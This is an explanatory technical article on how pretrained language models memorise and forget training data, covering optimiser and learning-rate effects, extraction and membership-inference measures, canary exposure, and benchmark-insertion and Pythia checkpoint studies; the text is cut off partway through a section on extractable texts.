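# Forgetting and unlearning in pretrained language models

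## Pretraining, memorisation and how forgetting is measured

A language model forgets a text from its training data when, during later training, it loses its advantage on that text compared with similar text outside the data. A language model is a neural network that outputs probabilities for the next piece of a text. Developers train one by passing a very large collection of documents through the network in order and adjusting it slightly after each portion. By the end, the network has been adjusted thousands of times for other documents since it processed an early one, and much of the early document's particular effect may be gone. Unlearning is a deliberate procedure meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a model after training. Both forgetting and unlearning bear on whether a model will reproduce a private email or a copyrighted page, and on whether its developer can do anything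 about it afterwards.

### Steps, batches and stages

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The next-token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, usually averaged over a text. A lower loss means better prediction. In base-2 logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits.

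Each training step computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of texts. The gradient is the direction of change in the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) that would raise the loss fastest, so the step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate, written η, sets how far they move. Because the loss at each step covers only the current batch, nothing in the basic procedure protects what the model learned from earlier batches, which is stored in the same weights.

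Small networks often go over their data many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Large language models usually make only one pass or a few, over a dataset that is large relative to the model. For a fixed amount of computation, about 20 tokens per parameter (weight) gives the lowest loss, a ratio known as the "Chinchilla" amount. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. In a single pass, each text contributes to one update unless the dataset contains copies of it, so whatever the model retains of the text at the end of training has lasted through every later update.

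This long first stage is pretraining. Many developers follow it with mid-training on a smaller, curated dataset, and then with fine-tuning, which is shorter training on examples of the behaviour they want. Both later stages change the same weights using different data, so forgetting can continue through them.

### The AdamW update and the learning-rate schedule

Most developers do not use the plain gradient step. Their long-standing default is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write one step as

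θₜ = (1 − ηλ) θₜ₋₁ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

where θ stands for the weights, m̂ for a running average of recent gradients, v̂ for a running average of their squares, and ε for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In words: shrink every weight by the small fraction ηλ, then move it against its recent average gradient, after dividing that gradient by its typical size. The shrinking is weight decay, and its coefficient λ is typically 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the peak in Yano and colleagues' experiments, each step takes 0.003% off every weight.

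The "W" in AdamW refers to a corrected form of weight decay. Earlier software added a penalty on large weights to the loss, and the optimiser then divided the penalty's gradient by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrank less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter applied the decay separately from this division, at the same rate for all weights. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) points out that in PyTorch the decay depends only on the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. The decay therefore weakens when the learning rate falls.

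And the learning rate does fall, in most runs. A schedule begins with a warm-up, in which η climbs from zero to its peak. After that, the most common plan for years was cosine decay, for which *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) has the formula

ηₜ = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min)(1 + cos πs)

with s running from 0 at the end of warm-up to 1 at the last step. GPT-3, Llama 2 and Pythia all used a cosine ending at 10% of the peak, according to Bergsma and colleagues. Their own experiments favoured a straight line down to zero. A model of 610 million parameters reached a lower loss with that schedule after 80 tokens per parameter than it did after 200 with decay to 10%.

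Cosine decay requires the developer to fix the total number of steps beforehand. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) attributes the rise of the warm-up–stable–decay schedule to this inflexibility. Under this schedule, η stays at its peak for most of the run and drops only in a final phase, which developers can start whenever they want a finished model. Yano and colleagues also tested a version without the final drop.

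The schedules leave very different learning rates late in training. The table ignores warm-up and gives η as a share of its peak.

| Schedule | Halfway | 90% through | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to 10% | 55% | 12% | 10% |
| Linear to zero | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Warm-up–stable–decay (linear drop to zero over the last fifth) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Constant after warm-up | 100% | 100% | 100% |

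The learning rate η affects forgetting because it controls both how much a text changes the weights when the model trains on it and how much later batches change them again.

### Losing a text, a fact or an ability

Researchers use the word "forgetting" for at least three kinds of loss. A model may lose a specific text, so that it no longer predicts that passage better than comparable passages. It may lose a fact, such as a person's telephone number, which it could have learned from many differently worded texts. Or it may lose an ability, such as translating from Welsh.

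A model can have one of these losses without another. In their survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) found no universally accepted definition of memorisation and sorted the existing ones by how exact the recall must be. Their example is a training sentence that gives John Smith's phone number. A model might never reproduce that sentence but still connect the man with the number in a sentence of its own, revealing private information that a test for the exact wording would miss.

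Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, point out that a model can become less accurate on a whole category of data while its weights still carry detectable traces of individual examples. It can also stay accurate on the category after those traces have faded, because it has learned the general pattern.

### From catastrophic forgetting to forgetting events

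Research on forgetting in neural networks began with the loss of learned abilities. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the "ones" addition sums, then trained it on new material, and found that it could no longer do the sums. The network forgot abruptly, whereas people in comparable experiments forget gradually. Ratcliff obtained the same result in 1990 with networks of several types and sizes. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits these two papers with bringing the problem to researchers' attention. Some early work measured forgetting by "savings", which is how much less training a network needs to relearn the old material than it needed to learn it the first time. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* mentions this method. A network can give wrong answers and still relearn quickly, which suggests that it retained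 some of what it had learned.

In those experiments the data changed from one task to another. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, asked whether forgetting also happens when the task stays the same. They treated each batch as a small task and tracked individual images as a classifier trained. A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an image correctly at one point and wrongly at a later one. They checked each image only when it appeared in a batch, so their counts are lower bounds.

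The amount of forgetting depended heavily on the data. Across five training runs, 91.7% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection never suffered a forgetting event once learned, compared with 31.3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. When the researchers gave a random fifth of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, every mislabelled image was forgettable. They also split 10,000 CIFAR-10 images randomly into two halves and alternated training between them. Performance on one half slipped while the network trained on the other, though both came from the same source, so forgetting evidently does not require a change of subject.

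Their test does not apply directly to pretraining, because a model trained for a single pass sees most texts only once, and a passage of prose has no label for the model to get right or wrong. Studies of language models therefore use other measures.

### The loss gap and verbatim extraction

The simplest measure is the loss gap, which is the average loss on comparable unseen texts minus the average loss on the training texts. The comparison is essential because, as Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Secret Sharer*, any decent model of English will give a nursery rhyme a lower loss than a string of random words, even if only the random words were in its training data. Raw loss also changes as training continues. Suppose that just after training on a batch, the model's loss is 2.6 on the batch and 3.0 on unseen text, and that much later both are 2.5. The loss on the batch has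 improved, but the gap has fallen from 0.4 to zero, so by the definition at the start of this section the model has forgotten the batch.

Verbatim extraction tests whether a model can reproduce a training text word for word. The tester gives the model the opening of the text and lets it continue, taking the most probable token each time. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested the Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised only if the next 32 tokens matched exactly. They also computed a memorisation score, the share of those 32 positions at which the model's token matched the original.

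Even the graded score is strict, because it compares the two texts position by position. In one illustration, the true continuation is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud". A model that produces "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax" scores only 0.3, because "they" and "are" are swapped and the extra word "really" shifts every later word by one position.

### Membership inference and canary exposure

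Membership inference tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The basic method classifies a text as a member if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold. Some texts have a low loss whether or not a model trained on them, so better methods set a separate threshold for each text, usually by comparing models trained with and without it. Testers report the method's accuracy, or how many true members it finds at a fixed false-positive rate.

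Exposure is a measure for canaries, artificial texts that researchers insert into the training data so as to test for them later. Carlini and colleagues devised it in *The Secret Sharer*. They chose a template such as "The random number is", filled the blank at random, and put the result into the training set. After training, they ranked every possible filling by the probability the model gave it. Then

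exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the true one)

With 1,048,576 possible canaries (2²⁰), a true canary has an exposure of 20 bits at rank 1, 10 bits at rank 1,024, and 1 bit at rank 524,288, halfway down the list. Chance alone therefore gives a median exposure of 1 bit. Jagielski (2023) calculates in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that the mean under chance is higher, about 1.44 bits, because a few canaries rank near the top by luck.

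Jagielski also shows how exposure translates into membership inference. If the median canary has an exposure of 10, an attacker can label a text a member whenever its loss is below that canary's. This rule will correctly identify half of the inserted canaries and mislabel about one in 1,024 of the canaries left out of training.

Exposure values from experiments with different numbers of candidates are not directly comparable, because the maximum possible exposure depends on that number. Ranking every candidate also takes a lot of compute, so researchers often rank the canary against a random sample, which lowers the maximum, or fit a curve to the losses of a sample and extrapolate, which removes it.

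### A definition with the test built in

Jagielski and colleagues found that ordinary image, speech and language models forget examples over time. Their definition of forgetting includes the attack used to measure it. A training procedure (A, α, k)-forgets an example if, k steps after the example's last use, the privacy attack A succeeds at a rate no higher than α. Suppose A is membership inference, α is 50% and k is 10,000. The example then counts as forgotten if, 10,000 steps after its last use, the attack is no better than chance at telling a model that trained on it from one that did not.

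The definition is deliberately limited to one attack, so a stronger attack may still find the example. Unlearning, in its strict form, requires every possible attack to fail. An example that the model never memorised also counts as forgotten, with k equal to zero. An experiment therefore has to show that the attack worked soon after training on the example before it can treat a later failure as a loss.

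### Why the measures disagree

The same model can pass one of these tests and fail another on the same text, depending largely on the prompt. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, extracted 33% of their test sequences from a model with 6 billion parameters when they supplied 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they supplied 450. The weights were the same in both tests, so the difference came from the length of the prompt. Their sample leaned heavily towards duplicated text, so neither figure estimates the share of all training data that the model had memorised. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that adding other text before the prompt also changed the results, most for openings of 32 tokens and less for those of 64 or 128.

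A canary with high exposure may still not be extractable, because it can be more probable than the other candidates without being what the model would generate. In *The Secret Sharer*, the number 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates, but the most probable digit after the template was 0. Starting from the template and picking the likeliest digit at each step would therefore not have produced the number. The same study tested Google's Smart Compose, which completes sentences in emails. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, meaning it was about a thousand times more probable than a random alternative, but it was still far from extractable. In another experiment, with about 2³⁰ candidates, a purpose-built search never recovered a canary whose estimated exposure was below 31 and always recovered one above 33. For similar reasons, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026)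 argues for reporting exposure and exact recovery separately.

An all-or-nothing test can also detect memorisation late. On Pythia, *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that exact 32-token extraction lagged behind the token-by-token build-up of memorisation. Such a test can make forgetting look sudden, because one wrong token out of 32 means failure, even though the loss on the passage may hardly have changed. A fall in the number of extractable texts is therefore weak evidence that the model retains no trace of them.

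Extraction can also overstate how much a model has memorised. Carlini, Lee and colleagues ran their test on GPT-2, which had been trained on a different dataset, and it completed about 6% of the sequences correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. A model can still complete texts like these even if it has completely forgotten the particular copies it trained on.

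## Experiments that insert marked texts and track how long they last

Researchers can measure forgetting directly by inserting their own text into the training data at a known step, then training on ordinary data and testing the model at intervals. They know how many copies of the text the model trained on and when it last did so, which is often hard to determine for text that was already in the data. A test soon after the insertion confirms that the model learned the text.

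Researchers also need to know how the model would have done without the insertion. Jagielski and colleagues trained a second model with the same random seed, architecture and data order, but no canaries. That doubles the computing needed for training, so others make the comparison within one model. They collect similar texts, insert a random subset and hold back the rest. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) did this with benchmark questions, the standard test items developers use to compare models. If such questions leak into the training data, a model may score well because it has memorised the answers. The researchers held back 10,000 questions and inserted others between 4 and 144 times. They measured forgetting by how much the gap in accuracy or loss between the two groups shrank.

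The comparison fails if the held-back texts are too similar to the inserted ones. Bordt and colleagues found near-duplicate questions, or questions whose text gave away the answer to another, in every common benchmark they examined, and filtered them out. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) missed some such questions in a fill-in-the-blank test. Their model answered more than half of the held-back questions correctly, while an otherwise identical model trained without any insertions answered almost none. The inserted and held-back questions shared their opening sentences.

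### How quickly the advantage disappears

Jagielski and colleagues trained language models with 110 million parameters for a single pass over a large collection of web text, which took 83,216 steps. At 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through training, they added one batch of 4,096 canaries, which were sequences of random tokens. Each batch held 256 different canaries, with between 1 and 100 copies of each. The canaries reached an exposure of about 2 bits and returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps, or about an eighth of the run. Canaries with more copies started at a higher exposure and took longer to return to chance.

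An exposure of 2 bits indicates weak memorization, since it only places the true canary in the top quarter of the candidates. All copies of a canary were also in the same batch, so repetition strengthened a single update instead of spreading the copies across several updates.

In the benchmark experiments, Bordt and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on 15 times the Chinchilla amount of data. One Chinchilla amount for a model of that size is about 2.5 billion tokens. They inserted the questions between the first and second Chinchilla amounts. After one more Chinchilla amount of clean text, the model was still more accurate on the inserted questions than on the held-back ones, however many times the inserted questions had been repeated. After five, the difference had disappeared, even for questions that had appeared 144 times.

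They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, which has 6.9 billion parameters and whose developers published its training data and intermediate checkpoints. They took a checkpoint, inserted all the questions from four benchmarks four times each, and resumed the original training. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After another 25,000 steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Accuracy on two of the benchmarks was no longer significantly higher than before the insertion, and on the other two it was still about 2 points higher.

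Wei and colleagues tested a wider range of material: book passages, news-like articles, invented biographies, chats and test questions, with up to 256 copies of each. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of training in each run. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised the texts. Checkpoints from every 2,000 steps show that, in all four quarter-long windows, memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose during the insertions, peaked at the end of them and then declined.

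The 75 billion clean tokens after the first quarter are a little over three Chinchilla amounts for a model of this size, so the result falls between the smaller model's tests at one and five Chinchilla amounts. It extends those tests to longer runs and more kinds of text, but not to larger models, for which the evidence on fresh data still comes from OLMo-7B.

### Recycled data and the forgetting baseline

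An earlier experiment had suggested that forgetting stops partway. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters for dozens of epochs on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia. At some point they trained once on the held-out validation set, then returned to the normal data. They tracked how often the model's most probable next token in the validation text was correct. This share fell quickly at first, then levelled off at what they called the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. In the smallest model, the baseline was about the same whether the validation set was inserted in the 14th, 39th or 63rd epoch.

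Part of this baseline probably reflects general skill, which also grows with model size, rather than memory of the inserted batch. Tirumala and colleagues did not separate the two by subtracting the accuracy on comparable unseen text. The models were also still changing after the share had levelled off, because their perplexity on the batch (the exponential of the loss) kept rising. However, when the researchers trained on the batch several times before returning to the normal data, the baseline rose by about a percentage point, which points to real retention.

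Bordt and colleagues, whose experiment had a comparison group, offer an explanation for the baseline. They repeated the experiment on the 124-million-parameter model, but after the insertion they trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, about the size of WikiText-103. The loss gap stopped shrinking and settled above zero, whereas with a steady supply of new text it had kept shrinking until the accuracy difference was gone. The baseline therefore seems to come from repeating the data. A likely reason is that a model soon fits a small dataset closely, after which the updates become smaller and do less damage to other information in the weights, though the experiment does not test this.

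Large pretraining runs repeat their data a few times at most, so they are much closer to the experiment with new text.

### Facts that build up over several exposures

A model usually encounters a fact in more than one text as it learns it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens between those encounters. The researchers had GPT-4 write passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training data while continuing to train OLMo checkpoints with 1 and 7 billion parameters. In one condition, the model received the same passage ten times, 100 steps apart. In another, it received ten different wordings, and in a third, it received the passage only once.

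The researchers tested the model on each passage using sentences with the final phrase removed, and recorded the log probability it gave to the correct phrase. Some sentences came directly from the passage, some were paraphrases, and others required the model to combine information from several sentences.

The log probability jumped after every exposure. The jump took several steps because AdamW averages recent gradients, and then the gain began to shrink. If the next exposure came soon enough, its gain added to what was left of the previous one. The original sentences gained most and the combined ones least, but in most conditions the gains on the combined ones faded most slowly.

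Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, even on tests in a new wording, but those gains faded faster. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the two conditions were at a similar level. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason models improve when developers remove duplicates from the training data.

Wei and colleagues compared training on identical copies with training on paraphrases in finished models of 8 billion parameters, and the result depended on the test. Given a whole biography except for one personal detail, the model trained on identical copies always picked the right detail from a list, while the model trained on paraphrases did so 89% of the time. Given only the person's name, the paraphrase model was more accurate. The model trained on paraphrases of multiple-choice exam questions scored at chance on the originals.

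### Logarithmic, power-law and exponential forgetting

To describe how the gains fade, Chang and colleagues defined retainability, the share of the gain that is left t steps after its peak:

R(t) = (log probability at t − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the peak − log probability before the first exposure)

R is 1 at the peak that follows the last exposure, and 0 when the model has lost everything it gained. They found that R falls in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

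R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁)

Each doubling of the time since the peak therefore removes the same share of the original gain. In the OLMo-7B checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens, the constant a for the original sentences was 0.25 after training on identical copies and 0.21 after training on paraphrases.

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic. Under a power law, each doubling would remove the same fraction of whatever was left, and the curve would never reach zero. Under an exponential law, each equal stretch of steps would remove the same fraction of what was left. Suppose that 80% of a gain remains after 100 steps and 60% after 200. The three laws then predict:

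| Steps since the peak | Logarithmic | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 400 | 40% | 45% | 34% |
| 800 | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 25% | 1% |

At 400 steps, the predictions are still so close together that noisy data could fit any of them. The OLMo measurements covered about 1,000 steps after the last exposure, and the model's full training took hundreds of thousands of steps.

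Whether forgetting follows a logarithmic curve or a power law matters most for rare facts. A logarithmic curve reaches zero at a definite point, and Chang and colleagues use this property to propose a "learnability threshold". If a fact appears less often than the threshold, each gain disappears before the next one arrives, and the model will never learn the fact however long it trains. Under a true power law, a little of every gain would remain, so the model could slowly learn even rare facts. Chang and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis and expect it to differ between kinds of fact.

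Other data also show forgetting slowing over time, but they don't establish which formula describes it best. In the WikiText experiment, the share of correct tokens dropped by about 0.01 per epoch soon after the insertion and by 0.001 or less at the end, which looks like an exponential decline towards a floor. Jagielski and colleagues also inserted canaries into the training data of a speech-recognition model. Exposure fell from 14.0 bits to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after they removed the canaries, then took another 40,000 steps to reach about 2. However, both models were training repeatedly on the same data, so a floor would be expected. Comparing the formulas fairly would require one long run on new text, with all three fitted to the same curve. For now, there is strong evidence that forgetting is fastest at the start and then slows, but only weak evidence for any particular equation.

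### Repetition, dilution and spacing

Models remember a text better when the training data contains more copies of it. When Bordt and colleagues inserted questions at random points in 7 billion tokens of training data, a model with 350 million parameters gained 11 percentage points on questions with 4 copies, 25 points on those with 12 and 51 points on those with 144. The same number of copies has less effect in a longer training run. With 12 copies, their smallest model gained 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount of data, but had no measurable gain at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

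Wei and colleagues found this dilution at larger scale. They made the same insertions in the training data of two 8-billion-parameter models, spread over 100 billion tokens for one and 500 billion for the other. On nearly all their tests, the model with the longer run had memorised less at a given number of copies. A text with 256 copies appeared about once every 190 steps in the shorter run and once every 930 in the longer one, so what the model memorised from each copy had about five times as long to fade before the next.

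They also ran membership inference on the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The table gives the best score among four attacks on passages from little-read books. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a random inserted passage above a random held-back one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Copies inserted | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
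| 16 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These attacks could barely detect passages that were inserted only once. They scored 0.55 on the single-copy group, but they also scored 0.52 on an 8-billion-parameter model that had never trained on any of the passages, so part of the 0.55 could be noise. In the shorter runs, however, accuracy rose on three of the inserted benchmarks after one exposure to each question.

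It is less clear whether the spacing of the copies matters. Bordt and colleagues sorted their questions by the average position of the copies in the training run. Questions whose copies appeared mostly early gave the smallest advantage at the end, as expected. Questions with an average position near the middle gave the largest advantage, ahead of those whose copies appeared mostly late. The researchers interpret this as a benefit of spreading copies through training. But copies bunched in the middle could also produce that average, so a cleaner test would fix the gaps between copies in advance.

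Tirumala and colleagues fixed the gaps between copies and found that the spacing changed the baseline by only about 0.001. They measured what the model retained long after the last copy, on recycled data, whereas benchmark questions with evenly spread copies had often appeared again shortly before the test. Diminishing returns may explain why spreading copies out could work better than grouping them at the end. In the OLMo experiments, a passage produced its largest gain at the first exposure, so a tenth copy may add little if it arrives while the model still remembers the first nine.

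Batch size affects how often a passage must recur for a model to retain it. Chang and colleagues reduced the batch in OLMo-7B from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each exposure then had a larger immediate effect, since the passage made up more of its batch, but they extrapolated that the gains would disappear dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens. Part of the difference arises because the smaller batch means 16 times as many updates for the same amount of text.

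### Larger models gain more and take longer to forget

A larger model retains more of the inserted text when the training data is held fixed. In the benchmark experiments, four copies of a question in 7 billion tokens raised benchmark performance by 5 percentage points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. Chang and colleagues found that each exposure to a passage raised the log probability more in OLMo-7B than in OLMo-1B. In the membership table above, 16 copies in the larger model were about as easy to detect as 64 in the smaller one.

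Developers usually train larger models on more data, though, and model size and data have opposite effects on forgetting. Bordt and colleagues also ran their OLMo experiment on the 1-billion-parameter version. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters, and when they stretched the smaller model's forgetting curve by that factor along the token axis, the two curves nearly coincided. This suggests that forgetting depends on tokens per parameter, at least for these two models.

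If the rule holds more widely, texts inserted early in training should have little lasting effect on modern production models. Five times the Chinchilla amount of data, or about 100 tokens per parameter, was enough to erase the advantage from 144 copies, and many recent models train on several times that. However, the rule is based on one pair of models from the same family. In models trained on only the Chinchilla amount, four copies scattered through training still raised accuracy by 6 points at 124 million parameters and by about 16 points at both 774 million and 1.6 billion.

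### How earlier training changes what a model keeps

A network that starts from random weights forgets much more abruptly than one that has had some pretraining. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, on 23 groups of facts in turn, such as people's native languages and product manufacturers. Each group contained 10,000 facts in five wordings. After the last group they began again with the first, and they tested the models on every group at every stage.

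Models that started from random weights did well on the group they had just learned, but their score on that group often dropped to zero once they had learned the next. Repeating the cycle did not help. Most of the remaining score came from overlap between the answers, because a model that has just learned one set of countries will get some questions right about another. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but they lost less with each cycle and eventually retained all 23 groups. Models with longer pretraining learned the facts faster and retained them better.

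This differs from inserting texts into ordinary pretraining, because the model trained on no general text between the groups, and every group changed the subject completely. In ordinary pretraining, further training seems to eventually stop helping models retain inserted texts. Jagielski and colleagues found little difference in exposure between canaries inserted 10% and 50% of the way through training. In OLMo-7B, facts faded more slowly at 1.5 trillion tokens than at 170 billion, but Chang and colleagues traced this to the lower learning rate late in training. The difference disappeared at equal learning rates.

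The results are compatible if most of the change happens early. At 170 billion tokens, OLMo-7B had already passed its Chinchilla-optimal amount of training data. OLMo-1B fits this explanation less well, because its earliest tested checkpoint still learned facts erratically after a similar number of tokens.

Cao and colleagues also noticed that scores on a group of facts fell most when the next group was closely related to it. In the early cycles, a pretrained model's score on a group sometimes collapsed, then recovered after training on an unrelated group, without further training on the original facts. Much of that knowledge must have remained in the weights even when the test did not detect it.

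### Traces that only a full replay can find

Jagielski and colleagues tested for hidden traces in an extreme case. They trained a small image classifier on pictures of clothing in a fixed order, and gave an attacker the full dataset and that order. The attacker could repeat the training with and without a particular example and compare the results with the real model. For examples from the fifth epoch, this attack was still 97% accurate after 95 epochs. An attacker without that information did steadily worse as training continued.

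A simple case shows why. Suppose that a model consists of one number, θ, and learns the average of its data by gradient descent:

θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − 2η(θᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ)

If two runs differ in a single example and train on the same examples afterwards, every later step multiplies the difference between them by 1 − 2η. If η is 0.1, that factor is 0.8, and after 100 steps the difference is about two ten-billionths of its original size. In exact arithmetic it never reaches zero, so anyone who can compute both runs can tell them apart.

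An attacker who does not know which examples came later has a harder task, because the random variation from those examples is much larger than the trace. The researchers proved an upper bound on how well such an attacker can distinguish the two runs. The bound falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps, and it is higher for unusual examples. When they report that fully deterministic training does not forget, they mean that an attacker who can replay the training will always find the difference. They showed this for the small classifier and the averaging problem. Replaying a large language model's training would require its complete data and as much computation as the original run.

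Training on more data does not always erase an earlier example's influence. In a clustering problem constructed to show this, with three groups of points but only two clusters, a single outlier determined which groups the algorithm merged, and the algorithm kept that solution as more data arrived.

### What random canaries can show about ordinary text

A string of random tokens is a useful test text because the model cannot predict it from general knowledge, so any improvement in predicting it must come from the insertion. Later documents will not contain the same string by chance, so the researchers also know when the model was last trained on it.

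Unlike a random canary, a sentence about a well-known event shares its wording and facts with thousands of other documents, some of which will renew the model's memory of it later in training. Related documents can also interfere with that memory, as they did in the experiments with groups of facts. The lifetime of a random canary therefore does not show how long a model will remember a fact that other texts repeat.

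Experiments by Jagielski and colleagues give only limited support for treating canaries as a worst case, where a model that has forgotten them will have forgotten ordinary text as well. In their image experiments, hard examples took longer to forget than easy ones. Their language-model canaries are a poor basis for the argument because the models had barely memorised them to begin with. In OLMo-7B, four copies of benchmark questions produced a large gain, some of which remained 25,000 steps later.

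When a random string is embedded in ordinary text, whether a model reproduces it can depend on how much of that text is in the prompt. Wei and colleagues ended each invented biography with a random identification code. Their models could often reproduce the code when given the rest of the biography, but produced a generic sentence when given only the person's name. The models reproduced the email addresses, also randomly generated, accurately with either prompt. A test with bare canaries can't detect this difference because it has no surrounding text to vary.

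Results from ordinary text may not hold for random strings. Bordt and colleagues caution against applying their findings to privacy, because a model may forget a unique identifier at a different rate from a benchmark question.

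## Evidence from the saved checkpoints of released models

To track an inserted text, researchers have to train a model or resume training one. They can avoid this when a model's developers have published its checkpoints and the exact order of its training data. Researchers can then look up the step at which the model trained on a real passage and test the checkpoints saved before and after it.

Most of this work uses the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same English documents in the same order. Their developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and more often at the start. *Pythia* (2023) describes a script, released with the models, that reproduces the contents of every batch. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens, so the 1,000-step checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. One version of the models was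 trained for about one and a half passes over a deduplicated dataset of 207 billion tokens.

The drawback is that causes are harder to isolate. Researchers can't choose which passages recur in the data, and a passage with a low loss may simply be easy to predict. Random shuffling of the data helps with the second problem. Whether a passage came up at step 5,000 or step 90,000 was random, so large groups of passages from different points in training should be similar on average.

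### Comparing each batch with text the model never saw

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, separated memory from easiness with a method called difference-in-differences. Economists use it to estimate the effect of a policy, by comparing how much things changed in places that adopted the policy and in places that didn't. Here the "policy" is training on a batch, and the comparison group is text that the model never trained on:

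memorisation = (fall in loss on the batch) − (fall in loss on the unseen text)

Both falls start from the last checkpoint before the model trained on the batch. Suppose that this happened between steps 9,000 and 10,000, with these invented losses:

| Checkpoint | Loss on the batch | Loss on unseen text | Gap | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 9,000 (before) | 2.90 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Step 10,000 (just after) | 2.78 | 2.98 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
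| Step 35,000 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The plain loss gap at step 35,000 is 0.15, but 0.10 of that was there before the model trained on the batch. Training on the batch accounts for the other 0.05, which is half the effect at step 10,000.

The gap between the loss on a training batch and the loss on unseen text is a fair estimate of the effect of training on the batch only if the two were equally hard to begin with. Difference-in-differences needs a weaker assumption, that the two losses would have fallen by the same amount without training on the batch. Repeated passages can still bias the estimate. An earlier copy lowers the starting loss and makes the effect look smaller, while a later copy makes the effect look more lasting. Lesci and colleagues therefore used the models trained on deduplicated data and analysed only the first pass through it. They sampled about 100 sequences from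 each stretch of 1,000 steps, plus 2,000 unseen ones, and computed the loss on all of them at 96 checkpoints.

Every stretch had a measurable effect just after the model trained on it. On average, the effect then shrank for about 25,000 steps (50 billion tokens) before levelling off. It was larger and lasted longer in the bigger models, and in the 70-million-parameter model it did not last to a later checkpoint. By the end of the first pass, many stretches no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recent stretches had the largest effects. With only 100 sequences per stretch, an effect that seems to be missing might be too small to detect. The average over all stretches, which is less noisy, stayed above zero in the larger models.

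The differences between sizes fit the earlier finding that forgetting depends on tokens per parameter. The smallest model trains on one and a half times its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text between consecutive checkpoints, while the largest trains on less than its Chinchilla-optimal amount in the whole first pass through the data.

*Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training* used an extraction test and found the same advantage for recent text. Data from the final cooldown phase, when the learning rate falls, was much easier to extract than earlier data, although the model had trained on it fewer times. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the lower learning rate is the cause.

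### Extractable texts from every part of training

The Pythia developers had earlier reached a different conclusion. They expected the finished model to have memorised more of the data from late in training. To check, they ran the exact 32-token extraction test on every training sequence with the 12-billion-parameter model, then counted the successes in each batch of 512 sequences, in training order.

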